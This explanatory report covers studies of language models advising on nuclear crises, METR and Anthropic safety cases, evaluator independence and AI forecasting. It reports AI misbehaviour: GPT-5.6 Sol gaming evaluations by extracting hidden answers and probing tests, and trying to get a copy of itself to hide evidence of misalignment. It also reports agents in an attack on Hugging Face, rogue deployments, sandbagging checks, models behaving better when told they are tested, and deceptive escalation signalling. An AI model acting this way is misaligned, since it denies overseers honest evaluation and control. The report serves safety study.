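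Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The human comparison is especially useful because it helps distinguish a reckless model from a scenario that would push anyone to escalate.

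In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated much longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

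Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes were also poor deterrents. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response.

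In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game to the other models, but in games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75 percent of its matches against those same models. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would still have badly misjudged how it behaved in games with a deadline.

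Payne stresses that the scenarios are deliberately artificial. The games had winners, territory counted towards victory, and in some prompts a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. A model that uses nuclear weapons under these rules may be acting as a competitive board game player would. The lack of concessions is harder to explain this way, since a losing player can sometimes benefit from making a small concession to gain time.

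*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which used single questions, gave much lower figures. It posed 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the country that the model was advising and sometimes adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

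Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this often could help make such threats seem normal.

Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, while Jensen and colleagues' 2 percent is a share of answers, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. With two players and an average of nearly 16 turns, each of Payne's games contained about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of the games would include it. A 9 percent chance per decision would raise that to 95 percent. Real decisions aren't independent, since one side's strike makes another more likely, but a small risk in each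 answer can still become a large one when officers consult a model many times during a crisis.

### How stable the answers are

In the test by Jensen and colleagues, a model's answers to the same prompt often varied. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42 percent. An officer who asked such a model once would not know that a second try might produce the opposite advice.

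However, a model that answers consistently isn't necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios but was also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, though only 1.9 percent of the time.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time for North Korea and about 10 percent of the time for the United States. Some of the difference may reflect accurate knowledge of how those states behave. Jensen and colleagues don't call it a bias, because they have no neutral standard to compare the answers with.

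A model's advice can also depend on the language it reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of an escalating conflict and let them decide only the tenth. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, so it could launch without fear of retaliation. The main finding, as Jensen and colleagues summarize it, is that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine engaged when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Such refusals would offer little protection in a military headquarters, where officers routinely run exercises.

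In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) found that models also answer differently when told they are being tested. He asked 20 models how willing they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to start a full-scale war. Each scenario set five factors to low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it.

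The sentence lowered the score for all 20 models, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It also changed which factor influenced the scores most, from the chance of success (in 17 models) to civilian deaths (in 12). This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths was weak. If a less obvious test has a similar effect, developers' safety evaluations will make models look more restrained than they are in actual use. But Chupilkin tested only this one blunt sentence and doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone.

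### What a simulated crisis can and cannot show

Simulations are useful for finding ways a model's advice can go wrong. If a model reverses its recommendation when someone repeats the question, or recommends far more aggressive action when given a deadline, a defence ministry has reason for concern before buying it. Neither finding depends on the scenario being realistic in every detail.

Simulated crises give poor estimates of how often a model's advice would lead to disaster. Jensen and colleagues point out that their multiple-choice questions left out ordinary options such as consulting allies, sending private signals or asking for more information. They also had no human answers for comparison. A real military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and might behave quite differently from the model alone. All of these results also apply only to the versions tested,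 and armed forces replace their models.

None of the experiments by Payne, Jensen and colleagues, or Chupilkin measured how people respond to the model's advice, which is their largest omission. Jensen and colleagues list this among the subjects for future research. Suppose a model wrongly recommends a harsher step in 20 percent of crises, and officers follow one in ten of these recommendations. The advice then causes a needless escalation in 2 percent of crises. If time pressure raises the model's error rate to 30 percent and leads officers to follow half of its wrong recommendations, the risk rises to 15 percent, mostly because officers follow the advice more often.

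More capable models won't necessarily give safer advice. Payne found that all three models reasoned well about credibility and the opponent's intentions, and often forecast moves accurately. Claude used this skill to build trust with honest signals when the stakes were low, then escalated further than it had announced once the conflict turned nuclear. Strong reasoning could also make bad advice more persuasive to a commander.

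### When the threshold is a decision to delegate

The inability argument fits military AI poorly because commanders can use a system before it is good enough, or refuse to use one that is good enough. The formula for how long a safety margin lasts therefore can't date the start of the danger, because it assumes the danger begins when a system reaches a required level of ability.

Military plans are better evidence of when delegation will spread. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV, the Pentagon describes current practice in the new version as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". That reasoning doesn't depend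 on the systems being accurate, because an army that expects to lose by being slow may accept a weapon that makes more mistakes.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, but it remains a concept. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Pentagon has until October 1, 2027 to set out how to establish it. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal year 2028, including "autonomous fires", which covers weapons such as artillery and missiles. These dates are goals, and military programmes often run late, but they suggest that US commanders could have considerably more autonomous weapons within about two years.

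Delegation can also increase without anyone deciding to increase it. Suppose software suggests 600 targets a day and five officers each spend ten hours reviewing them, which gives them five minutes per target. If better software suggests 6,000 targets a day and the staff stays the same, they have 30 seconds. A person still approves every strike, so the army can truthfully say that a human is in the loop, but each decision now depends mostly on the software's output. Under the revised doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it and to raise the tempo of operations, which would tend to increase this kind of delegation.

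Some commanders are cautious. According to AP, Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must first be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". This threshold depends on people's confidence, which can change even if the weapon doesn't. A run of successful missions could make officers confident in a system that has not yet faced a clever opponent.

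### What Washington and Beijing said

A political commitment could limit delegation to AI regardless of what the systems can do. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On November 20, 2026, the day after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader US-China understanding. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the White House had not responded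 to a request for further comment before publication.

China's public account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted remarks don't mention military decisions.

Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly in the same interview. He said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Requiring human involvement in any military decision would mean that a person has to take part in every strike, whereas under a rule that covers only the launch of major operations, a general could order an offensive and then leave the weapons to select their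 own targets. News reports of the agreement rely on Bessent's interview, Trump's remarks and Xinhua's summary, and none of the reports quotes an agreed text that would show which version the two leaders meant.

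## Risk assessments that conclude the danger is low for now

AI companies and outside evaluators have mostly argued that the danger is low because AI systems lack the ability to cause a catastrophe. They sometimes set this out as a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to do catastrophic harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument for that conclusion. The first is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able, the second is that control measures are strong enough to stop it, and the third is that it is trustworthy enough not to try. The fourth, which might be needed for much more powerful AI, is to defer to AI advisers that have earned credibility. The main assessments since August 2025 relied at first on inability, but have increasingly relied on control and trustworthiness.

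### The inability argument and its weak points

Applied to the freight company's agent, the inability argument has four premises.

1. Every path to a catastrophe requires the agent to replicate without help.
2. Any agent that could replicate would have a time horizon of at least R hours.
3. This agent's horizon is below R hours, and the test brought out its full ability.
4. No newer model that the company adopts in the next six months will reach R hours.

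If all four are true, the agent will not cause a catastrophe in the next six months. But an agent could do great damage from inside the company without copying itself. A horizon measured on software tasks could miss an agent that is unusually good at fraud. The agent might have held back during the test, or the evaluator might have given it a poor harness. The developer might also make a breakthrough, or already have a much better unreleased model.

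Suppose an evaluator is 90 percent sure of each of the four premises and the doubts are independent. The chance that all four hold is then only 66 percent. That doesn't imply a 34 percent chance of catastrophe, since even if a premise is false, the agent may still be harmless because it has no inclination to escape or because the company's security is good. But for the argument alone to justify 99 percent confidence, the evaluator would have to be about 99.75 percent sure of each premise.

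*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. The most detailed examples for loss of control come from METR, which usually calls the dangerous scenarios "unlikely" or "very unlikely" within a stated scope, a weaker claim than total inability.

### GPT-5, August 2025

METR had been testing models since 2023, when it evaluated GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. Its August 2025 assessment of GPT-5 went further and considered whether near-future models could cause a catastrophic loss of control. METR concluded that further development was very unlikely to lead to rogue replication or a drastic speed-up of AI research unless the trend broke dramatically or OpenAI changed how it built or used its models.

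Two kinds of access supported the premise that the test had brought out GPT-5's full ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about whether the measurements might be misleading. METR's Lucas Sato later explained that METR had redacted details of this checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning from the public report. Outsiders therefore could not read all of OpenAI's answers, but Sato said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

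METR's finding had no expiry date. It covered "incremental" development, which METR defined as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that this scope is circular, because even if slightly better models are safe, we still don't know when OpenAI will have a model that is more than slightly better. METR decided to define the scope by calendar time or computing power in future, and three months later it limited its next finding to six months.

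### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025

In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected that OpenAI's models would stay below a 20-hour horizon for six months and argued that 20 hours was not enough for either scenario. Part of its reasoning was that speeding up AI researchers' work tenfold would require agents that needed hardly any oversight. If an agent instantly writes code that would take a researcher 60 minutes, but the researcher then spends more than 6 minutes checking and correcting it, the work is less than ten times as fast. METR thought checking would take longer than that in at least some areas, because it expected agents with a 20-hour horizon to fail more than a fifth of the time on tasks that take a person a day.

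METR also relied on its experience that agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks. In early 2025, its study of experienced open-source developers found little or no gain in productivity from AI, even though the agents of the time had horizons of about an hour. This was good evidence in November 2025, but a year later METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The earlier study may still be right about the tools it tested, but it no longer supports a general expectation that strong benchmark results will bring little practical speed-up.

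The evaluation took two weeks. OpenAI gave METR an early version of the model on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 12, METR learned that a bug might have affected the newer version, so it collected its main results after that date. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. This schedule left little time to try other harnesses or investigate surprises, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

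METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that it had underperformed on purpose. An AI monitor reviewed some of the transcripts. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples of reasoning about deliberate underperformance. METR called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like to be. Its stronger argument was that the result agreed with other benchmarks and with what OpenAI expected given the computing power it had used. To produce that agreement, a model that was holding back would have had to do so consistently across several tests.

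Other parts of the assessment depended on OpenAI's statements that it had not suppressed relevant abilities, had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, and it had no practical way to check most of them from outside.

The six months ended in May 2026. METR's worst-case projection, which it regarded as an aggressive extrapolation, was that OpenAI would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April. This was fairly close to the actual results at Anthropic, the leading company, whose models had reached about 12 hours in February and roughly 16 by May. METR's finding still held, because the projection was about OpenAI and 16 hours is less than 20.

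Models have probably passed 20 hours since then, as Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours suggests. METR had said only that danger begins somewhere above 20 hours, so passing this level doesn't show that any model can replicate, but it does mean that the November 2025 argument no longer applies. Anyone who still claims that models can't replicate needs either a higher figure for the required ability or a different kind of evidence.

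### Inside four companies, February and March 2026

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, released in February, relied on published research in judging that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers almost the same period, February 16 to March 16, but METR had access to unpublished information and considered a less severe scenario.

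Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI and how fast their AI was improving. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and an exercise in which a tester worked inside Anthropic to probe its safeguards. It assessed each company's use of AI as a whole rather than a particular model. This makes sense for rogue deployments, because an agent can start one inside the company before the public has heard of the model the agent runs on.

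METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, so the inability argument had already failed for those. It still held for deployments robust enough to survive serious attempts to remove them. This agrees with Bengio and colleagues' conclusion, since a small deployment that a company can shut down is an early sign of loss of control rather than an example of it.

METR's finding described the situation in one four-week period, whereas METR had extended its finding for OpenAI's model into the future. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and warned that the situation would soon change. The attack on Hugging Face four months later didn't contradict the finding, because the agents never set up a lasting deployment.

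### GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

By June 2026 METR could no longer give a reliable time horizon for a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested the model on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with that harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests evaluators would use to score it.

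The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The same choice had moved GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is equivalent to about 16 months of progress at the recent rate or 32 months at the long-run rate. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

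METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It reasoned that the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared suggested the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. This inference is reasonable for one model, but it compares the model with other models instead of with the ability that a catastrophe would require. If five successive models each doubled the horizon and each seemed only a modest step beyond the last, the fifth would have a horizon 32 times as long as that of the model before the series. Evaluators therefore need to check periodically whether models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and METR could no longer do this with its software tasks.

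METR also drew some reassurance from internal incidents in which the model had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Because OpenAI had caught this overt misbehaviour and reported it to METR, METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection.

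This reasoning is an argument about trustworthiness and control. Visible misbehaviour is reassuring because it suggests that detection works. If evaluators see none, the model may be safe or may be hiding its misbehaviour well. They can tell which only with evidence from inside the company, such as whether developers trained the model in ways that reward concealment. METR said that a traditional test before release can't provide such evidence.

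METR published its assessment on June 26. Two weeks later, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's finding about automated research may still be correct, because the attack is not evidence of whether the model could replace researchers. But the attack weakens the reassurance METR drew from OpenAI's monitoring, since the monitors did not cover the tests in which the attack began.

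### Anthropic's reports on its own models

Anthropic began publishing arguments of this kind with a pilot report in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted version and some internal evidence, including the evidence behind its conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

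Outside review has changed some of these documents. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version that Anthropic sent it in March, and expected the public report to change accordingly. METR also wrote two versions of its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that Anthropic based its judgement of the risk mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. METR considered this evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, drawing on its own time horizon estimates, early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, and what people had learned about Opus 4.6 since its release. A conclusion can thus be right even when the developer's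 published argument for it is poor, but a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have the evidence that comes from its use after release.

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the changes since February. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

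The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies much less on what the models cannot do than METR's 2025 assessments did. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm without people noticing. That is the only claim mainly about ability, and most of the others concern how the models are disposed to behave and whether safeguards would stop them. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it already knows about, misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has found.

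Anthropic considers this last kind very unlikely because it has experience with earlier models, has deliberately tried training processes that might produce misaligned models, has examined how it trained the current ones, and has tested their alignment. But it considers catastrophic harm from such misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, so the reassurance depends heavily on the misalignment not existing. As a made-up example, if there were a 2 percent chance that a model was pervasively misaligned and a 60 percent chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.8 percent. It would be lower if such a model might also lack the ability or opportunity to cause one. If the chance of misalignment were 10 percent instead, the risk with the same safeguards would be 4 percent.

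Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities or dispositions might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognize tests more often than it thinks. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, both the alignment tests and Anthropic's experience with earlier models would be misleading, so the four reasons for trusting the models are not independent evidence.

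The report also contains Claude's review of the assessment. The review may help find mistakes, but it can't count as independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

### METR's two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed the misalignment and automated research sections separately, with very different levels of access. For the misalignment section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. The review, published on October 20, questioned Anthropic's method but affirmed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find gaps in its argument and claims that go beyond the evidence presented, but they can't find evidence that the company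 left out.

The other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on November 5 as part of METR's 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe they had.

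Both findings can be true, since an early-warning threshold should come before the danger. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic planned, by the time it crossed this line, to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduces. People therefore still played a large part in deciding what the next model would be.

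"Plausible" seems the right word because METR's interval for the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores (1.5 to 2.8) includes the threshold of 2. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October 2026, and July is even harder to judge. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the evidence more firmly, writing that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed" (quoted by thezvi), but she was interpreting METR's report after its publication and had not made a separate measurement.

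The estimates had moved quickly. thezvi adds that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more.

### From "not reached" to "met" in under three months

On November 5, the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon report its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

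Anthropic's policy allows it to act on such a forecast, so the filing leaves open whether any existing model had doubled the pace. Cotra's reading is that the doubling had already happened, but Anthropic treats the threshold as met in either case.

The August statement that the models had not reached the threshold stood for 88 days. It may have been accurate when Anthropic made it, but a "not yet" can soon be out of date when the measured quantity is already near the threshold. If an index of progress is at 1.8 and the threshold is 2, a company that reports every six months could easily go from "not reached" to "well past" between two reports. Judging by expected progress reduces this problem, because the company can act before its measurements are conclusive. However, outsiders can't check an expectation as they could check a benchmark score, particularly when it concerns models that only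 the company has seen.

Anthropic still rates the catastrophic risk as "low," even though the threshold has been met. The threshold concerns the pace of progress, and Anthropic changed only its assessment of that pace in the filing.

### How independent METR's findings are

All these assessments depend on cooperation from the companies. METR has published 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR can't investigate a company's internal models without that company's consent.

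The terms have varied a good deal.

| Assessment | What METR could examine | The company's power over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The model and some of its reasoning for two weeks; OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI had to review and approve the report |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | The best internal models; non-public information about their use and progress | Companies could withhold non-public information or leave without notice, but could not block the report |
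| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model with and without its guardrails; its reasoning; updated answers from OpenAI | OpenAI had to review and approve the report |
| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| Anthropic's automated research section, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

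A legal right to block publication can influence a report even if the company never uses it. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response. Jurkovic and colleagues likewise report that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review and that their conclusions stayed the same. There is no particular reason to doubt either statement, but METR warned that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust oversight.

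The arrangement for the *Frontier Risk Report* gave METR more freedom but created a selection problem. Any company could leave before it had approved the non-public information about itself, and METR would not have announced its departure. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave. Four companies took part to the end, but readers can't tell whether others started. METR's general conclusion therefore covers only companies that stayed, and the risk may have been higher at others.

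METR was unusually open about how its relationships with the companies affected its work. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and mentioned them only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. A reader of the Substack version objected that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This is a fair description of the incentive, though METR's candour lets readers make some allowance for it.

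Redactions mattered most in the November assessment, because they covered most of the key evidence. In a small number of cases, Anthropic had not let METR see relevant information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem. Outsiders would lose little by trusting METR's summary if the evidence pointed clearly in one direction, but when experts can interpret it in different ways, outsiders need to see it to judge which interpretation is best.

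METR's record includes disagreements that a captured evaluator would probably have avoided. It criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February report, and in November it contradicted the company on whether its models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, days before Anthropic said the threshold had been met. However, all the reviews of Anthropic's reports agreed that the risk was low. That could be because the risk was low, but these matching conclusions reveal little about whether METR could publish a different one. No company has yet had to respond to a finding that its models pose a high risk.

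Common rules for outside evaluations would help. Staff at METR (2025) contributed to one such standard, AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency. Giving outside evaluators the right to publish a finding of high risk without the developer's approval would be especially valuable, because a developer has more reason to delay that finding than any other.

### Models that outsiders have not assessed

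Assessments also fall behind the models. METR published its review of the July 15 models 113 days after that date. At the recent growth rate, time horizons double in about that time. In the meantime, Anthropic finished training two more models, which The Indian Express identifies by the codenames Model 3 and Model 4. METR used scores from the newer models to estimate the pace of progress, but its agreement that catastrophic risk was low applied to the July models.

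On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

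David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned in October and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he thought the remedy had to include a change of culture as well as new rules. thezvi notes that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction and has more ordinary concerns. His resignation is therefore better evidence about how carefully OpenAI works than about whether its models could escape control.

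The Axios report is more directly relevant, but it is hard to weigh. "Many" employees could be a small share of the staff at companies that employ thousands, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. A model can also be unsafe to release because criminals would misuse it, even if it could never sustain a rogue deployment. But these employees had seen models that none of the assessments above covers, and difficulty with containment bears directly on loss of control. Their doubts don't refute the finding that the July models posed a low risk, but they are a good reason not to extend it to the companies' newest models without a new assessment.

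The debate among staff about keeping future models for internal use makes such an assessment more important. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It would protect the public from misuse by customers, but an internal agent may have access to the company code, computing power and training runs it would need for a rogue deployment or sabotage. Under its current proposals, METR would examine whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, without assuming that the agents lack the ability to do harm.

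## Expert forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

METR's and Anthropic's risk assessments apply to existing models and go out of date within months. Anyone planning further ahead, such as a legislature whose safety rules will take effect in 2028, has to rely on forecasts of what later models will do. Published forecasts for broadly similar milestones differ by more than twenty years, so it matters how forecasters arrive at their dates and how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

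### Surveys, panels, markets and models

Surveys ask many people questions, which they usually answer quickly, and their answers are never scored for accuracy. Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly and often include superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 7 cents implies a probability of about 7 percent. Markets are poorly suited to forecasting catastrophes, because a trader who correctly bet on human extinction could never collect the payout.

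Panels can also make conditional forecasts. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how AI progress and society would change under several hypothetical conditions. Such forecasts can help evaluators judge what a test result would mean for the world, though 18 forecasters are only enough for a trial.

A scenario model calculates a date from explicit assumptions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published a simple one in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Let u be how many times faster AI makes programmers today. The model assumes that the gain, u − 1, doubles every d months, so the time until AI makes them U times faster is

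T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, estimated that u was 2 and d was 5 months. He set U at 20 for an "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Reaching that level takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts it in May 2028. Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold gain in April. If u starts at 4 instead of 2, the wait falls to 13 months.

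The group's full model can also start from companies' revenue or METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three starting points gave about the same date. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views.

### Why rare events are hard to score

Suppose the freight company asks two forecasters every January how likely its agent is to start a hidden copy of itself that year. One always says 2 percent and the other always says 10 percent. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

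| Outcome | Score for 2% | Score for 10% | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden copy | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 |
| Hidden copy | 0.9604 | 0.8100 | 0.1504 |

In a year with no hidden copy, the first forecaster leads by less than a hundredth of a point. A single hidden copy would erase a lead built over 15 such years. If the true risk is 10 percent a year, there is still a 35 percent chance of ten years in a row without one, after which the worse forecaster would have the better record.

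The company can't wait that long to learn which forecasters to trust. Having a person approve every new server pays for itself only if the yearly risk is above 2 percent, so two forecasts with nearly equal scores can lead to opposite decisions.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score, because no one would be alive to score them if they came true. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used an ordinary scoring rule for questions that would resolve by 2030. According to the forum post *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament scored the other forecasts by how close they came to the median forecast of participants the forecaster had not interacted with. The post's author thought this might discourage people from using evidence that is hard to put into words. This method also rewards conformity, since someone who believes the risk is 20 percent but expects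 everyone else to say 1 percent gets the best score by saying 1 percent.

### What forecasters expect now

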